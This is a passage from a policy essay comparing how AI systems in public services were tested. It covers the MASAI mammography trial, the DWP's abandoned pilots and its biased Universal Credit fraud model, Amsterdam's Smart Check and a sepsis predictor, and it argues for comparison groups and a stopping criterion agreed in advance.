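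Other harms may appear only after years of routine use. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors became worse at colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel) without AI once they were used to having it. They found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a simple before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop, but screening programmes that adopt AI should check for the same problem.

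None of this makes MASAI a weak trial, because it answered the most urgent safety question, which was whether radiologists could do much less reading without missing many more cancers. Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening, and they have far better evidence for it than most agencies have for their software.

### What Britain dropped, and what it kept

In January 2025, British newspapers reported that the DWP had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes. *AI use for welfare system in doubt* (Toth, 2025) named two of them. Aigent summarised evidence for decisions about disability benefits, and A-cubed helped jobcentre staff find guidance. The government replied that such projects are meant to be short and that it didn't expect all of them to last.

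"Dropped" is misleading, at least for A-cubed. A month earlier, the minister Andrew Western (2024) had told parliament, in an answer headed *Department for Work and Pensions*, that the project had been a successful test of the idea and that the department had gone on to create another tool. There is no similar public explanation for Aigent. It might have been inaccurate, too expensive or unwanted, so it can't be counted as evidence of either rigour or fear.

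Some British projects ended for more ordinary reasons. In 2026 the technology department closed four AI pilots, including Redbox, which summarised documents for civil servants. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) quotes the minister as saying the pilots had worked, but "more modern, widely available platforms" had overtaken several of them. The department also wanted the staff for other work. If this account is true, the decision was sensible and had little to do with safety.

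The DWP has been much slower to give up a system that affects claimants directly. Since 2021 it has used a machine-learning model to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. An advance is a loan that helps new claimants pay their bills until their first regular payment. The model flags risky requests, and an employee decides whether to refuse them.

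*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, by flagging about 7,000 requests for advances that staff then refused. The department has not said what the model cost. Fraud in advances fell a lot, but mostly because of other controls. A spokesperson said the model was "three times better at identifying fraud risk", which is hard to interpret without knowing what it was compared with.

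The department's own analysis found that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect". It was more likely to flag people aged 35 and over, even though those flags were less likely to be right. It also flagged foreigners more often than British people, but staff refused the flagged requests at about the same rate for both groups.

The DWP treats that equal refusal rate as reassuring. Amsterdam had considered and rejected a similar standard. Suppose the model flags 20 of every 1,000 British applicants and 40 of every 1,000 foreign ones, and half of the flags in each group are wrong. The refusal rates are equal, but 20 innocent foreign applicants per 1,000 wait while somebody checks them, compared with 10 British ones. Some refusals may also be due to automation bias, so a refusal isn't proof of fraud.

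The department promised to retrain the model and kept using it. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026) reported that the department was testing another model, which chooses existing claims for review. Again, staff are to make the decisions.

This is the same department whose head complained that blame holds back innovation. That complaint can still be true, because blame doesn't always favour caution. A manager who switches off a fraud detector risks headlines about being soft on cheats, while the people it wrongly delays seldom make the news. Fear of blame may therefore lead a department to drop a harmless office tool but keep using a weak fraud model.

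Accountability has made more information about the model public, but so far it hasn't improved the model much. We know about the model's weaknesses largely because of outside pressure. Campaigners spent years asking for the fairness analysis, and the savings figure came out in a letter to the Public Accounts Committee. But the department withheld information from 17 fields of the model's entry in the British register, arguing that the details could help fraudsters.

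### What the good tests had in common

MASAI and Smart Check produced useful answers because of how people tested them, and the DWP's model shows what happens without this:

| | Outcome measured | Compared with | Could people stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Cancers found and missed | Two readers, in a randomly chosen group | Yes, normal screening continued alongside it |
| Smart Check | Justified and needless investigations | Caseworkers, but only before the live pilot | Yes, and the city did |
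| DWP advances model | Flagged requests that staff refused | No published comparison group | Yes, but it is still running after five years |

The outcome was easiest to measure in medicine, where a woman either gets a cancer diagnosis within two years or doesn't. Amsterdam admitted that its label "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective. Welfare agencies can't fully remove this subjectivity, but they could have two people judge each case separately and see how often they disagree.

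Public accountability probably doesn't deserve the credit for MASAI. The trial took place in a public screening programme, and its funders included the Swedish government and a cancer charity. But parliament didn't need to demand a comparison group. Medical researchers are expected to register a trial, choose the main outcome beforehand and publish the results in a peer-reviewed journal. Their colleagues would not have taken the study seriously otherwise.

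You could also call this accountability, since Bovens counted professional peers among the forums a public organisation answers to, but it isn't unique to government. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, works both at Lund University and at a mammography unit run by Unilabs, a private company, and the same professional standards apply to her in both jobs. A company that wanted doctors to trust its software would have good reason to run a similar trial.

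Medical norms don't always work either. Sánchez also describes a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. Given a patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model would have scored the first higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For medical norms to work here, someone had to ask for the test before hospitals relied on the model.

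Before a welfare department launches a fraud model, parliaments and auditors could ask what it will be compared with and what result would make the department abandon it. Amsterdam could have run a proper comparison in the summer of 2023 by sending a random half of its applications to Smart Check and the rest to caseworkers. Some applicants might have objected to being assigned at random, but the pilot the city ran put all of them through the experimental system.
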